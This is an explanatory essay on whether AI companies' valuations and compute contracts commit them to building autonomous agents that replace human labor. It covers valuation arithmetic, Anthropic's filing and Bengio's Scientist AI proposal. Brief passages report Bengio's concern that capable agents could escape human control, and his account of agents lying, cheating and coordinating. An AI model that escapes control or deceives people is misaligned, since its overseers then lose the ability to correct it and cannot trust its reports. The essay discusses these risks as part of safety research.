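# Do AI company valuations depend on automating human labor with autonomous agents?

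## The argument that capital commits AI companies to agents

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. Their best-known products are chatbots, which answer questions, but more and more of their work goes into autonomous agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line, without a person approving each step. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into these companies, in some cases at valuations above a trillion dollars. A common argument is that this investment makes sense only if AI takes over much of the work that employers now pay people to do, that only agents can take it over, and that the companies therefore could not stop building agents even if they wanted to.

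Whether this argument is right matters most to people who want the companies to build something else. The best known of them is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that highly capable agents could escape human control. They propose a different design, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but leave the acting to people. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that companies have a "huge commercial incentive" to build agents anyway, because replacing some of the jobs people do takes longer-term planning and agency. In the abstract of a 2026 lecture, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he again names the commercial value of automating human tasks, along with scientific advances,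 as a force driving the development of agents.

Bengio's claim is about incentives. The claim that capital *commits* the companies to agents is much stronger, and it requires premises that he does not supply.

### What Scientist AI would do

A Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. For a question X, a candidate answer Y, data D and theories T, the quantity it approximates is

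P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T,

where P(T | D), the weight of a theory, is proportional to P(D | T) × P(T). The factor P(D | T) measures how well the theory fits the data. P(T) is the theory's prior probability, which shrinks exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write the theory down, so that simpler theories count for more. No computer can sum over every theory, and a neural network would have to approximate the result.

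Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally simple theories fit the data on a new drug equally well. One theory implies an 80% chance that the drug damages the liver, and the other implies 10%. A Scientist AI should answer 45%, the average of the two. Ordinary training can produce a model that relies entirely on one of the theories, and such a model may confidently answer 10%.

Bengio and his colleagues rely on two features of the training to keep goals out of the system. First, the data distinguishes "someone said X" from "X is true". In his talk, Bengio gives the example of a job candidate who says "I agree with you". The model can take it as fact that she said this, but it has to infer whether she agrees, since she may have said it because she wants the job. Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, a property that *Safety from Honesty in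 a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls consequence invariance. If an election forecast moved votes toward the forecast result, for example, the system would earn no reward for that effect.

The 2026 paper proves an upper bound on the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could raise that share. The paper argues that both numbers are small but does not prove it. The bound also covers only the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the design, explains that if the wider system has to search or use tools, separate code that people can audit does that work, and a guardrail withholds answers that look too risky. A customer could still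 build an agent around the predictor, and the proof does not cover the safety of such agents.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions that agents propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. *AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the checking role with a software patch. An agentic program proposes to deploy the patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a deployment layer compares the forecast with safety thresholds to decide whether to let the patch through. A company can sell forecasts and hypotheses to a drug maker even if nobody builds agents, but it can sell checks on agents only if somebody is running them.

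Scientist AI is still a research program. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of frontier models. The 2026 paper sets requirements for turning raw text into the two-way "said" and "true" format but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Nobody sells Scientist AI yet, so estimates of what it could earn can't be based on actual sales.

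### What counts as an agent

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and have none. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply fits its data has no such preference, though it acquires one if its makers give one class double weight. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and limit the affordances to computing probabilities.

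In practice, commercial products can be sorted by who takes the actions. A non-agentic system returns an answer, explanation or probability and leaves every action to people. The table applies that test, and the three properties behind it, to six kinds of product. Its classifications are inferences from the criteria, and some could reasonably be different.

| Product | What happens between request and result | Class |
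|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers | The model writes text and a person decides what to do with it | Non-agentic |
| Chatbot that searches the web first | The system runs a search or two, then the model writes an answer | Non-agentic, with a small affordance |
| Research tool that browses for an hour | The model picks each step in light of the last and returns a report | Agent with narrow affordances |
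| Coding assistant | The model proposes code, and a person reads it and runs it | Non-agentic |
| Coding agent | The model writes, runs and corrects code until the task is done | Autonomous agent |
| Fixed script that calls a model | People set the steps in advance and the model fills in one of them | Non-agentic model inside ordinary automation |

Today's plain chatbots are non-agentic products, but in safety terms they are nothing like Scientist AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio distinguishes trial-and-error training for reasoning, for acting through tools, and for behavior that human raters approve of. Training for approval gives a model a goal of sorts, pleasing the raters, even if it never uses a tool. Chatbot sales are therefore evidence about the market for answers, but not about whether a Scientist AI could match the quality of those answers.

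A model that browses for an hour fits the definition of an autonomous agent, since it chooses many steps that no one approves. Yet it mostly reads, and the customer gets an answer. A vendor could also deliver some of the same service along LawZero's lines, with auditable code doing the searching and the model only judging the results. Anyone estimating how much answers alone could earn has to decide whether to count this product, and the choice may change the total.

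The coding assistant is non-agentic only as long as the person makes the decisions. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and letting outside software carry out the answers. A programmer who runs every suggestion without reading it plays the same role as that software.

The fixed script matters most for the economics because it can eliminate clerical jobs without using an agent. Suppose an insurer's script sends each claim to a model, receives a probability of fraud, and pays small claims if that probability is below a threshold. Nobody approves the individual payments, but the model pursues no goal, and employees chose the steps and the threshold beforehand. If the script instead asked the model an open question about what to do next and executed whatever came back, the system would be an agent.

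### Valuation, run rate and two ways of earning from labor

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A "fully diluted" valuation also counts options and shares that the company has promised to staff. For example, if investors pay $10 billion for 1% of a company, they value it at $1 trillion, although only $10 billion has changed hands. The $1 trillion reflects what investors expect the company's future profits to be worth, and the company doesn't owe that amount to anyone.

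Private AI companies usually report their sales as a run rate, which is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes the usual method as multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. According to AIFlow (2026), a secondary source, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds its monthly subscription revenue times 12.

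A run rate can differ greatly from booked revenue. Anthropic announced in May 2026, in a passage Willison quotes, that its run rate had passed $47 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It booked $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026), which draws on the registration statement (Form S-1) for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The two figures are compatible because $47 billion a year is about $3.9 billion a month, a level the company reached only in May. When a company is growing this fast, its run rate overstates past revenue and can understate future revenue. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter's analysis, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.9 billion, an annual rate of $67.6 billion.

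Labor-replacement revenue is money that customers pay for AI instead of paying wages for the same work. Augmentation revenue is money they pay for AI that makes the workers they keep more productive. Take another invented example, an office with ten clerks paid $60,000 each. Software that does the work of four of them saves $240,000 in wages, and the vendor can charge anything up to that. Software that makes all ten clerks 25% more productive adds the output of two and a half clerks, worth $150,000 at the same wage, provided the office can use the extra output. If the workload is fixed, eight clerks can handle it, and the employer may let two go. The same product then earns replacement revenue. The kind of revenue a vendor earns therefore depends partly on its customers' staffing decisions, and the vendor may not know which kind it is earning.

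### The four premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. To justify their valuations and pay for their compute commitments (contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years), frontier developers need very large revenue.
2. Revenue on that scale can come only from labor budgets, the money employers now spend on wages.
3. AI companies can win labor budgets only by selling autonomous agents.
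4. Investors can hold a company to this plan.

If all four premises are true, the capital commits the companies to building agents, but the conclusion does not follow if any one is false. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. Even if the argument fails, the companies may not be free to stop. They might build agents because their rivals do, or because governments want them for military purposes. Bengio and colleagues list both pressures alongside profit.

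AI companies' need for very large revenue can mostly be calculated from the return investors expect, the profit margins the companies can reach, and the size and terms of their compute contracts. Cabot Wealth puts Anthropic's contracts alone at $895 billion through 2045. Compute contracts create a firmer need for revenue than valuations do. If a valuation falls, shareholders take the loss, but a company has to cover its compute contracts unless it can cancel them or resell the capacity.

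The relevant evidence on labor budgets is what the companies tell investors about their market and who pays them today. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, comes close to stating the premise. He said that "one of the main sources" of return on the roughly trillion dollars going into data centers and chips will be AI that does workers' jobs much more cheaply, as Fore reports in *'Godfather of AI' predicts mass unemployment is on its way* (2026). His wording leaves room for other sources. Anthropic's S-1, in the passage Cabot Wealth quotes, describes the near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", which points toward augmentation. If software budgets, research budgets or payments for augmentation are large enough, the premise fails as stated.

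Whether only agents can win labor budgets depends on how much current revenue comes from agents, and on whether employers cut or redirect wages when they buy tools that just answer questions. The insurer's script is a small counterexample to the claim that only agents can, but the more important question is how much paid work is regular enough for people to lay out the steps in advance. Bengio's remark about jobs supports a weaker version of the premise, since he spoke of *some* of the jobs people do.

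Investors' power over a company depends on voting rights, on who appoints the board, and on what lenders and suppliers can demand if plans change. Ordinary shareholders may have little power in the one frontier developer that has filed for a listing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. He also reads the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic claims it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. That plan would also commit Anthropic to agents, but the pressure would come from competition and would remain even if investors were very patient.

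Bengio himself seems to think the companies still have a choice despite pressure from investors. In an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he grants that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and the race they believe they are in. He contrasts their position with that of LawZero, which has public money and no shareholders. But he insists that the executives have had a choice for many years.

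## How much revenue the valuations and compute contracts require

An estimate of how much revenue AI companies need can start from either the prices shareholders have paid or the compute contracts the companies have signed. Starting from share prices requires several assumptions. The contracts are less open to dispute, although press reports of the total value of Anthropic's contracts range from about $475 billion to about $1 trillion.

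### What investors have paid

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale to technology companies, including its suppliers Alphabet and Broadcom. The Tech Portal reports that the $83 price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only the shares that already existed, and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted. In May, Anthropic (2026) had announced a private round of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It had raised a total of $141.1 billion before the listing, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, so investors have now put in about $248 billion.

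The share price has swung widely since. The first trade, at $111.50, valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). By the end of that day the value was $1.76 trillion (Hindustan Times, *Will Anthropic's mega-valuation live up to the market's faith?*). In late November the shares closed at $82.79, just under the offer price (MarketBeat, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%*). On 3 December they traded at $121.04 (MarketBeat, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*), which works out at about $2.2 trillion fully diluted. The offering covered only about 5% of the fully diluted shares, and most earlier holders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell, so trading in a small part of the company is setting the value of the whole.

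OpenAI, which is still private, raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought at least $30 billion more at about $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Nairametrics (2026), citing Bloomberg. A few days later CNBC apparently put the total at $15 billion, according to a social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). OpenAI was still struggling to complete the round after Anthropic's listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which draws on the Financial Times. Some analysts think OpenAI may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion. It has moved its own listing to the first half of 2027.

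### From a price to a revenue figure

An investor who buys at a valuation V and wants a yearly return r needs the company to be worth V(1 + r)^T after T years, if it pays no dividends in the meantime. What it will actually be worth then depends on its profits. Investors commonly value a company at some multiple of its yearly profit, called the price-earnings ratio, k. Profit is revenue R times the net margin m, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. The company's value after T years is therefore k × m × R. Setting the two values equal gives the required revenue:

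R = V(1 + r)^T / (m × k)

If investors want a return of 12% a year for five years, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to grow to $2.64 trillion. With a price-earnings ratio of 25 and a net margin of 25% at the end of that period, it would need a profit of about $106 billion a year on revenue of about $423 billion. On the same assumptions, OpenAI at $1.25 trillion needs annual revenue of about $352 billion, and Anthropic at its early December price of about $2.2 trillion needs about $620 billion. The rise in Anthropic's shares from their late November low increased its required annual revenue by almost $200 billion in little more than a week.

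The largest technology companies have about this much revenue now. Alphabet takes in about $471 billion a year, Apple $478 billion, Microsoft $346 billion and Meta $241 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet*. Together, Anthropic at its offer price and OpenAI would need about $775 billion in annual revenue. The 76 software and IT services companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, bring in about $908 billion combined.

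Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualized. To reach $423 billion in five years, it has to grow by about 44% a year. That would be a sharp slowdown, since revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. But growth had already slowed from nearly 150% in the second quarter, and the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding agent and other products is approaching saturation. *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the company's finances who say it projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Steady growth of 44% a year would bring annualized revenue to only about $140 billion by the third quarter of that year, so meeting the projection would put Anthropic well ahead of the growth that the offer price requires. OpenAI needs a larger increase,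 to ten times the $35 billion it forecasts for 2026, though it expects revenue to triple in 2027.

All four inputs besides the valuation are open to dispute. The table changes one at a time, starting from a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

| Change to the illustrative inputs | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|
| None | $423 billion |
| Return of 8% instead of 12% | $353 billion |
| Return of 20% | $597 billion |
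| Three years instead of five | $337 billion |
| Ten years | $745 billion |
| Net margin of 15% instead of 25% | $705 billion |
| Net margin of 33% | $320 billion |
| Price-earnings ratio of 15 instead of 25 | $705 billion |
| Price-earnings ratio of 35 | $302 billion |
| Share count grows by 3% a year | $490 billion |

The last row shows the effect of dilution. If Anthropic keeps paying its staff partly in new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. With dilution of 3% a year for five years, the company has to be worth 16% more for the buyer to earn the same return. Starting from the $1.1 trillion valuation, which excludes options and promised shares, would lower the requirement to $310 billion, but that is too low because most of those shares will eventually have a claim on the profits.

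The required revenue depends on the margin and the price-earnings ratio only through their product, which equals the company's value divided by its revenue. The product is 6.25 in the illustration, but much higher for today's leading companies. Alphabet earned $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion and was worth $4.55 trillion in August, according to Fortune (2026), which gives a margin of 33%, a price-earnings ratio of 34 and a product of 11.3. For Nvidia, which earned $120.1 billion on $215.9 billion and was worth more than $5 trillion, the product is at least 23. If Anthropic in 2031 looked like Alphabet, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require only about $234 billion in annual revenue, and if it looked like Nvidia, about $114 billion. These ratios compare August share prices with the last full year's results, so they are somewhat high for companies that are still growing. They also come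 from the middle of an AI boom, so a buyer who relies on them is assuming that the boom will still be going in 2031.

At least one large investor seems to have made that bet. According to a summary by AllMind AI, the investment firm Coatue expected Anthropic to have revenue of $200 billion and earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $48 billion in 2031. It valued the company at about $2 trillion in 2030, or 41 times those earnings. The resulting margin of 24% is close to the one in the illustration, and would be lower on a stricter measure of profit. Coatue's valuation is so high relative to revenue mainly because the firm assumes later investors will pay that multiple.

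The formula can also be solved for the return a buyer would earn at a given price. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates this return at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that after next year Anthropic grows as fast as Alphabet did in its best ten years from a comparable size. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns between 2.2% and 4.5% a year over a decade, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. Both starting points are plausible because Anthropic has published so few quarters of results.

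Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, uses a larger revenue figure than most of these. He values Anthropic at $77 a share, or about $1.35 trillion, assuming that its revenue eventually reaches $1 trillion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. A longer time horizon probably explains part of the difference, since a ten-year horizon alone raises the illustrative figure to $745 billion. Damodaran also treats Anthropic's compute leases as nearly $500 billion of debt, while the formula counts such debts only to the extent that they lower the margin.

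### What the compute contracts require

In its amended registration statement of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. If Anthropic stopped growing now, these payments would exceed its revenue even before it paid salaries. It could cover the shortfall for a while, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the proceeds of the listing.

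A better test is how much revenue Anthropic would need to make these payments without spending a larger share of its revenue on compute than it does now. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost the company 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express (2026). At that ratio, it would need about $127 billion of revenue over the next year to cover $69.8 billion of compute, nearly double the current pace. Zion Research Group, an accounting research firm, estimates that about $700 billion falls due over the next five years, Mint reports. That averages $140 billion a year, which would require average annual revenue of about $255 billion at the same ratio.

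The contracts and the offer price imply similar growth. If Anthropic grew by 44% a year, as the $1.5 trillion valuation requires, it would take in about $1.16 trillion over the five years, and the $700 billion in contracts would be about 60% of that. The comparison is rough, because some of the money may go on chips that last beyond the year in which Anthropic pays for them. Still, even leaving the share price aside, Anthropic seems to need very large revenue unless it can get out of a good part of its contracts. Its customers are much less bound by contracts than it is. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay according to use, and many of them can use less.

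The Financial Times's Unhedged newsletter reached a higher figure by treating the commitments as capital invested in the business. As Mint describes the calculation, the newsletter rounded them to $1 trillion and asked for a 20% yearly return, in line with the record of Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. That is $200 billion of operating profit after tax. With an operating margin of 40% and a tax rate of 17%, also modeled on those companies, the revenue needed is

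$200 billion / (0.40 × 0.83) ≈ $602 billion a year.

The newsletter presented this as a rough calculation, and it probably overstates the need. Anthropic will pay the trillion dollars over roughly 15 years, and much of it is rent for computing capacity. A company already subtracts rent to calculate operating profit, but the newsletter's calculation counts much of that money again as capital that must earn 20%.

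Published totals for the commitments differ mainly because they cover different things. The table of contractual obligations was still blank in the October version of the filing, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, so reporters added up the contracts themselves. The Wall Street Journal counted more than $475 billion in agreements for computing capacity over seven to ten years, and more than $750 billion when it included chip leases. The New York Times added up agreements for computing power, chips and data centers and got as much as $807 billion, The Indian Express reports. Some of those payments depend on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver, so the eventual bill could be smaller. The $895.4 billion in the November amendment covers purchases and leases of every kind through 2045. Unhedged started from about $901 billion and added between $150 billion and $175 billion for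 commitments whose exact value Anthropic could not yet determine.

Some of these payments are much more certain than others. Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, The Indian Express reports. It owes most of this money, about $269 billion in total, regardless of how much capacity it uses. By contrast, either Anthropic or SpaceXAI could end their deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, at short notice from early 2027.

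OpenAI's equivalent figure is its projected spending on computing power, which it raised earlier this year to about $750 billion through 2030, according to the Wall Street Journal. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that would be $150 billion a year, well above the $105 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecasts for 2027. The company reported an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in a single quarter, so it depends on new money from investors or lenders in a way that Anthropic currently does not. But OpenAI can cut planned spending more easily than contracted spending, and TechCentral.ie reports that critics have questioned how reliable its non-binding spending commitments are.

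For the industry as a whole, Damodaran compares $4 trillion to $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure with total revenue to date of only $250 billion to $300 billion from AI products. In an interview quoted in finanzen.at's *Can Anthropic Reach $1 Trillion in Revenue in a Decade?* (2026), he said that either that revenue grows into the trillions or the companies will have to write off much of the spending. He did not give a yearly figure, but repaying $4.5 trillion over ten years with a 10% return would take about $730 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take up half of revenue, the industry would need nearly $1.5 trillion a year. The repayment period, the return and the share of running costs are illustrative assumptions, not sourced figures, and data centers also earn money from customers other than AI developers. Adding the developers' compute contracts to this sum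 would count the same money twice, because what Anthropic pays Google for computing capacity is part of the revenue from which Google recovers the cost of its data centers.

### Prices as averages over possible futures

A share price reflects everything that might happen to a company, weighted by how likely investors think it is. Say that investors see a 15% chance that Anthropic is worth $8 trillion and an 85% chance that it is worth only $0.3 trillion. These numbers are invented, but the average comes close to the valuation at the offer price:

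0.15 × $8 trillion + 0.85 × $0.3 trillion ≈ $1.46 trillion

The unlikely $8 trillion case provides about 82% of the valuation. With the same return, margin and price-earnings ratio as before, it requires revenue of about $2.3 trillion a year by 2031, while the $0.3 trillion case requires about $85 billion. Neither case comes close to $423 billion. The $0.3 trillion case, which is the most likely, requires hardly any growth, since Anthropic's revenue run rate was already $81 billion when it listed.

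This partly weakens the argument from valuations, because an investor can reasonably pay a price based on $1.5 trillion while expecting the company to fall far short of the required revenue. The valuation therefore doesn't set a target that managers must hit. But the example also suggests that shareholders who paid that price would have good reason to oppose any plan that gave up the small chance of enormous revenue. For instance, a cautious plan might make Anthropic worth $0.6 trillion for certain but rule out the $8 trillion case. The company would then be worth twice as much as in its most likely future under the old plan, but its valuation would fall by 59%.

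Analysts disagree enough to make such a spread believable. Damodaran's $77 a share is near the bottom of the range, Morningstar's fair value estimate is $92, and Arete Research's target is $300, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. At $300 the company would be worth about $5.4 trillion fully diluted. But disagreement among analysts doesn't show how uncertain any one investor is, and nobody outside the funds that bought the shares knows what odds they had in mind.

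Averaging does not help with the compute contracts, because Anthropic owes the minimum payments in bad years as well as good ones. With revenue of $85 billion a year and contract payments averaging $140 billion, it would spend far more on compute than it earned. Unless it could get out of some of the contracts, the company would probably be worth less than $0.3 trillion, and its shares might be worth nothing.

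### Prices that are mistaken or self-supporting

The investors may also be wrong. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings have argued for some time that the gap between what AI companies spend and what they earn looks like a bubble. Anthropic's filing did not change their minds. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (2026), they acknowledge the company's fast growth but think its spending commitments will make a $2 trillion valuation very hard to justify. If they are right, revenue will fall short of the required level, and buyers will earn less than 12% a year or lose money. The company can still carry on as long as it pays its bills.

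Ricardo Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed a model in which high prices change the economy that later determines what the companies are worth, so calling the prices either "justified" or a "bubble" is too simple. He wrote two versions of the model in 2026, and they conflict on an important point.

Both versions begin with the observation that adding capital normally brings diminishing returns. With a fixed number of workers, each new machine adds less than the one before. Caballero assumes that AI capital, such as a data center running trained models, can do workers' tasks. The effective supply of labor is then

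N = 1 + γK_ℓ,

where 1 stands for the human workforce, K_ℓ is the amount of AI capital and γ is the labor that each unit of it provides. Firms can now add machines and artificial workers together, so the return on capital stays level instead of falling. This lasts until shortages of data, power or organizational capacity prevent firms from using more AI.

Income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. If human and AI labor together receive 60% of output, for example, and AI doubles the effective supply of labor, human workers' share drops to 30%. Owners save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer, which eventually pushes interest rates down. Lower interest rates make it worthwhile to hold much more capital. The economy can therefore settle with either little capital and high interest rates or a lot of capital and low interest rates.

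Share prices determine whether it gets from one to the other, because they drive investment. In the model,

growth rate of capital = ψ ln(q) − δ,

where q is the market value of existing capital divided by what it would cost to replace, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. With invented values of 0.25 for ψ and 5% for δ, the capital stock stays constant when q is 1.22 and grows by about 5% a year when q is 1.5. An economy with little capital will stay where it is unless prices rise first.

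In the February version of *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) models investors as rational throughout. If they all expect the high-capital economy, prices jump and investment follows. Interest rates stay high for a while because the boom needs funding, but they later fall, and the lower rates justify the prices investors first paid. The same investors could also lose confidence halfway. Prices would then drop, investment would collapse and the economy would slide back, proving the pessimists right even if the technology had not changed. Prices in this version are self-supporting as long as investors keep believing in them. Caballero calls this a "possibility argument" and does not claim that current prices follow the pattern.

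The July revision of *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026) no longer has a boom with rational investors. It finds that rational investors in a low-capital economy would set prices that keep it there. The economy escapes only if investors overestimate the return on capital for a time. As results come in, they learn that they were too optimistic, and prices fall. The economy still reaches the high-capital state if they have built enough data centers and other capital by then, but otherwise it falls back. If it does reach that state, workers end up with higher wages, although a smaller share of income, and the investors who paid for the boom take the losses from the fall in prices.

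In the July version, AI could transform the economy while most people who bought shares at the peak still fail to earn their 12%. The computing capacity would exist, but the required revenue would not arrive on schedule, if at all. The model doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI would survive the fall in prices, because it represents all owners of capital as a single investor and includes no individual companies with contracts to pay. It also assumes that AI earns its return by doing workers' tasks, so it isn't evidence that the companies' revenue has to come from wages.

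## Where the revenue is expected to come from and where it comes from now

People who think Anthropic can earn $423 billion a year, the illustrative revenue requirement at its offer price, usually expect the money to come from office workers' wages. The second premise is the stronger claim that revenue on this scale can come *only* from those wages. The companies' statements to investors support a weaker version of the premise, and their published sales figures aren't detailed enough to show whether it is true.

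### What the companies tell investors

A company's total addressable market is the revenue it would have if it captured all the demand it could conceivably serve. Anthropic doesn't give this figure in its S-1, but it estimates that the work knowledge workers did in 2025 had an economic value of more than $40 trillion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* treats that as the company's implied total addressable market. PYMNTS notes that it is about a third of the world economy. The figure is not a forecast of Anthropic's revenue, which is expected to be far lower.

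Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* shows that companies have been stretching the idea of an addressable market for years. Snowflake, a data storage company, multiplies the number of potential customers by what each might spend. In its 2020 filing, Airbnb counted the entire $3.4 trillion people spend on stays and experiences, although it keeps only a fee on each booking. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, claimed a $28.5 trillion market in its filing earlier this year, most of it from projections of the AI market. Anthropic's figure covers the work itself, including work that no one may ever buy from a software company.

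Anthropic describes the $40 trillion as "economic value", and the value of work normally includes the employer's profit as well as the worker's pay. Some commentators read the figure as wages alone. Xataka's *El negocio que Anthropic promete a sus inversores vale 40 billones* calls it roughly the sum of knowledge workers' paychecks. Anyone comparing the figure with labor budgets has to reduce it to exclude profit. If we assume, for illustration, that knowledge workers receive 60% of the value they produce, their pay comes to about $24 trillion.

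Anthropic also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that investment in AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and says the impact could be greater. Spread over the six years from 2026 to 2031, that is $3.75 trillion a year, less than a tenth of the $40 trillion. The IDC figure is more useful because it is an estimate of what AI adds to the economy, and customers have little reason to pay more than that. Anthropic at its offer price and OpenAI would together need revenue equal to about a fifth of the $3.75 trillion.

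Sebastian Duesterhoeft, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, told the Financial Times that AI "captures labour spend", whereas ordinary business software competes for IT budgets, and that at some point AI will be "taking over human workflows end to end". According to The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software*, this reasoning lies behind the funding round that valued Anthropic at $350 billion, and it applies particularly to agents. The remark is good evidence of how one investor justified the price, but not of what other shareholders expect. The valuation at the offer price is more than four times as high, so anyone who bought at the listing for the same reason needs AI to capture much more labour spending.

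Anthropic's wording is milder. Its filing promises to make knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", which describes augmentation. But the filing calls this only the "near-term opportunity", which leaves room for something else later, and other statements from the company suggest that automation may follow. *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the company aims to move beyond conversational AI toward systems that carry out complex, multi-step professional tasks independently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*). A company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to keep forecasts of mass layoffs out of its prospectus, so the filing's wording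 is only weak evidence about Anthropic's plans.

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus yet, but its executives present agents as a main source of growth. According to Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026), chief financial officer Sarah Friar said revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. She credited coding products, cybersecurity products and assistants such as Dots, OpenAI's platform of AI agents for companies. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, also lists agents among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery, along with new models and aggressive price cuts.

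Some of what OpenAI sells as a substitute for labor doesn't need an agent. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for automating high-volume tasks such as invoice processing and data entry, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Clerks are paid to do this work today, but much of it is regular enough for a fixed script that calls the model at set points, like the insurer's script for claims.

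### How much of the saved wages a seller can keep

At $423 billion a year, Anthropic would be taking in about 1% of $40 trillion. That sounds modest, but it depends on two things. AI has to do a large enough part of the work, and the seller has to keep enough of the money that its customers save. For revenue that replaces wages,

R = W × a × c,

where R is revenue, W is the total pay of knowledge workers, a is the share of that pay that AI replaces, and c is value capture, here the share of the saved wages that the seller keeps as revenue. The table uses the illustrative $24 trillion for W and shows how large a has to be.

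| Seller's share of the saved wages | Wages AI must replace for $423 billion (Anthropic) | Wages AI must replace for $775 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 25% | 7% | 13% |
| 10% | 18% | 32% |
| 5% | 35% | 65% |

AI sellers can reach these revenues with little change in most offices if they keep half the savings. If they keep only a twentieth, AI has to replace about two thirds of all knowledge workers' pay to support just two companies.

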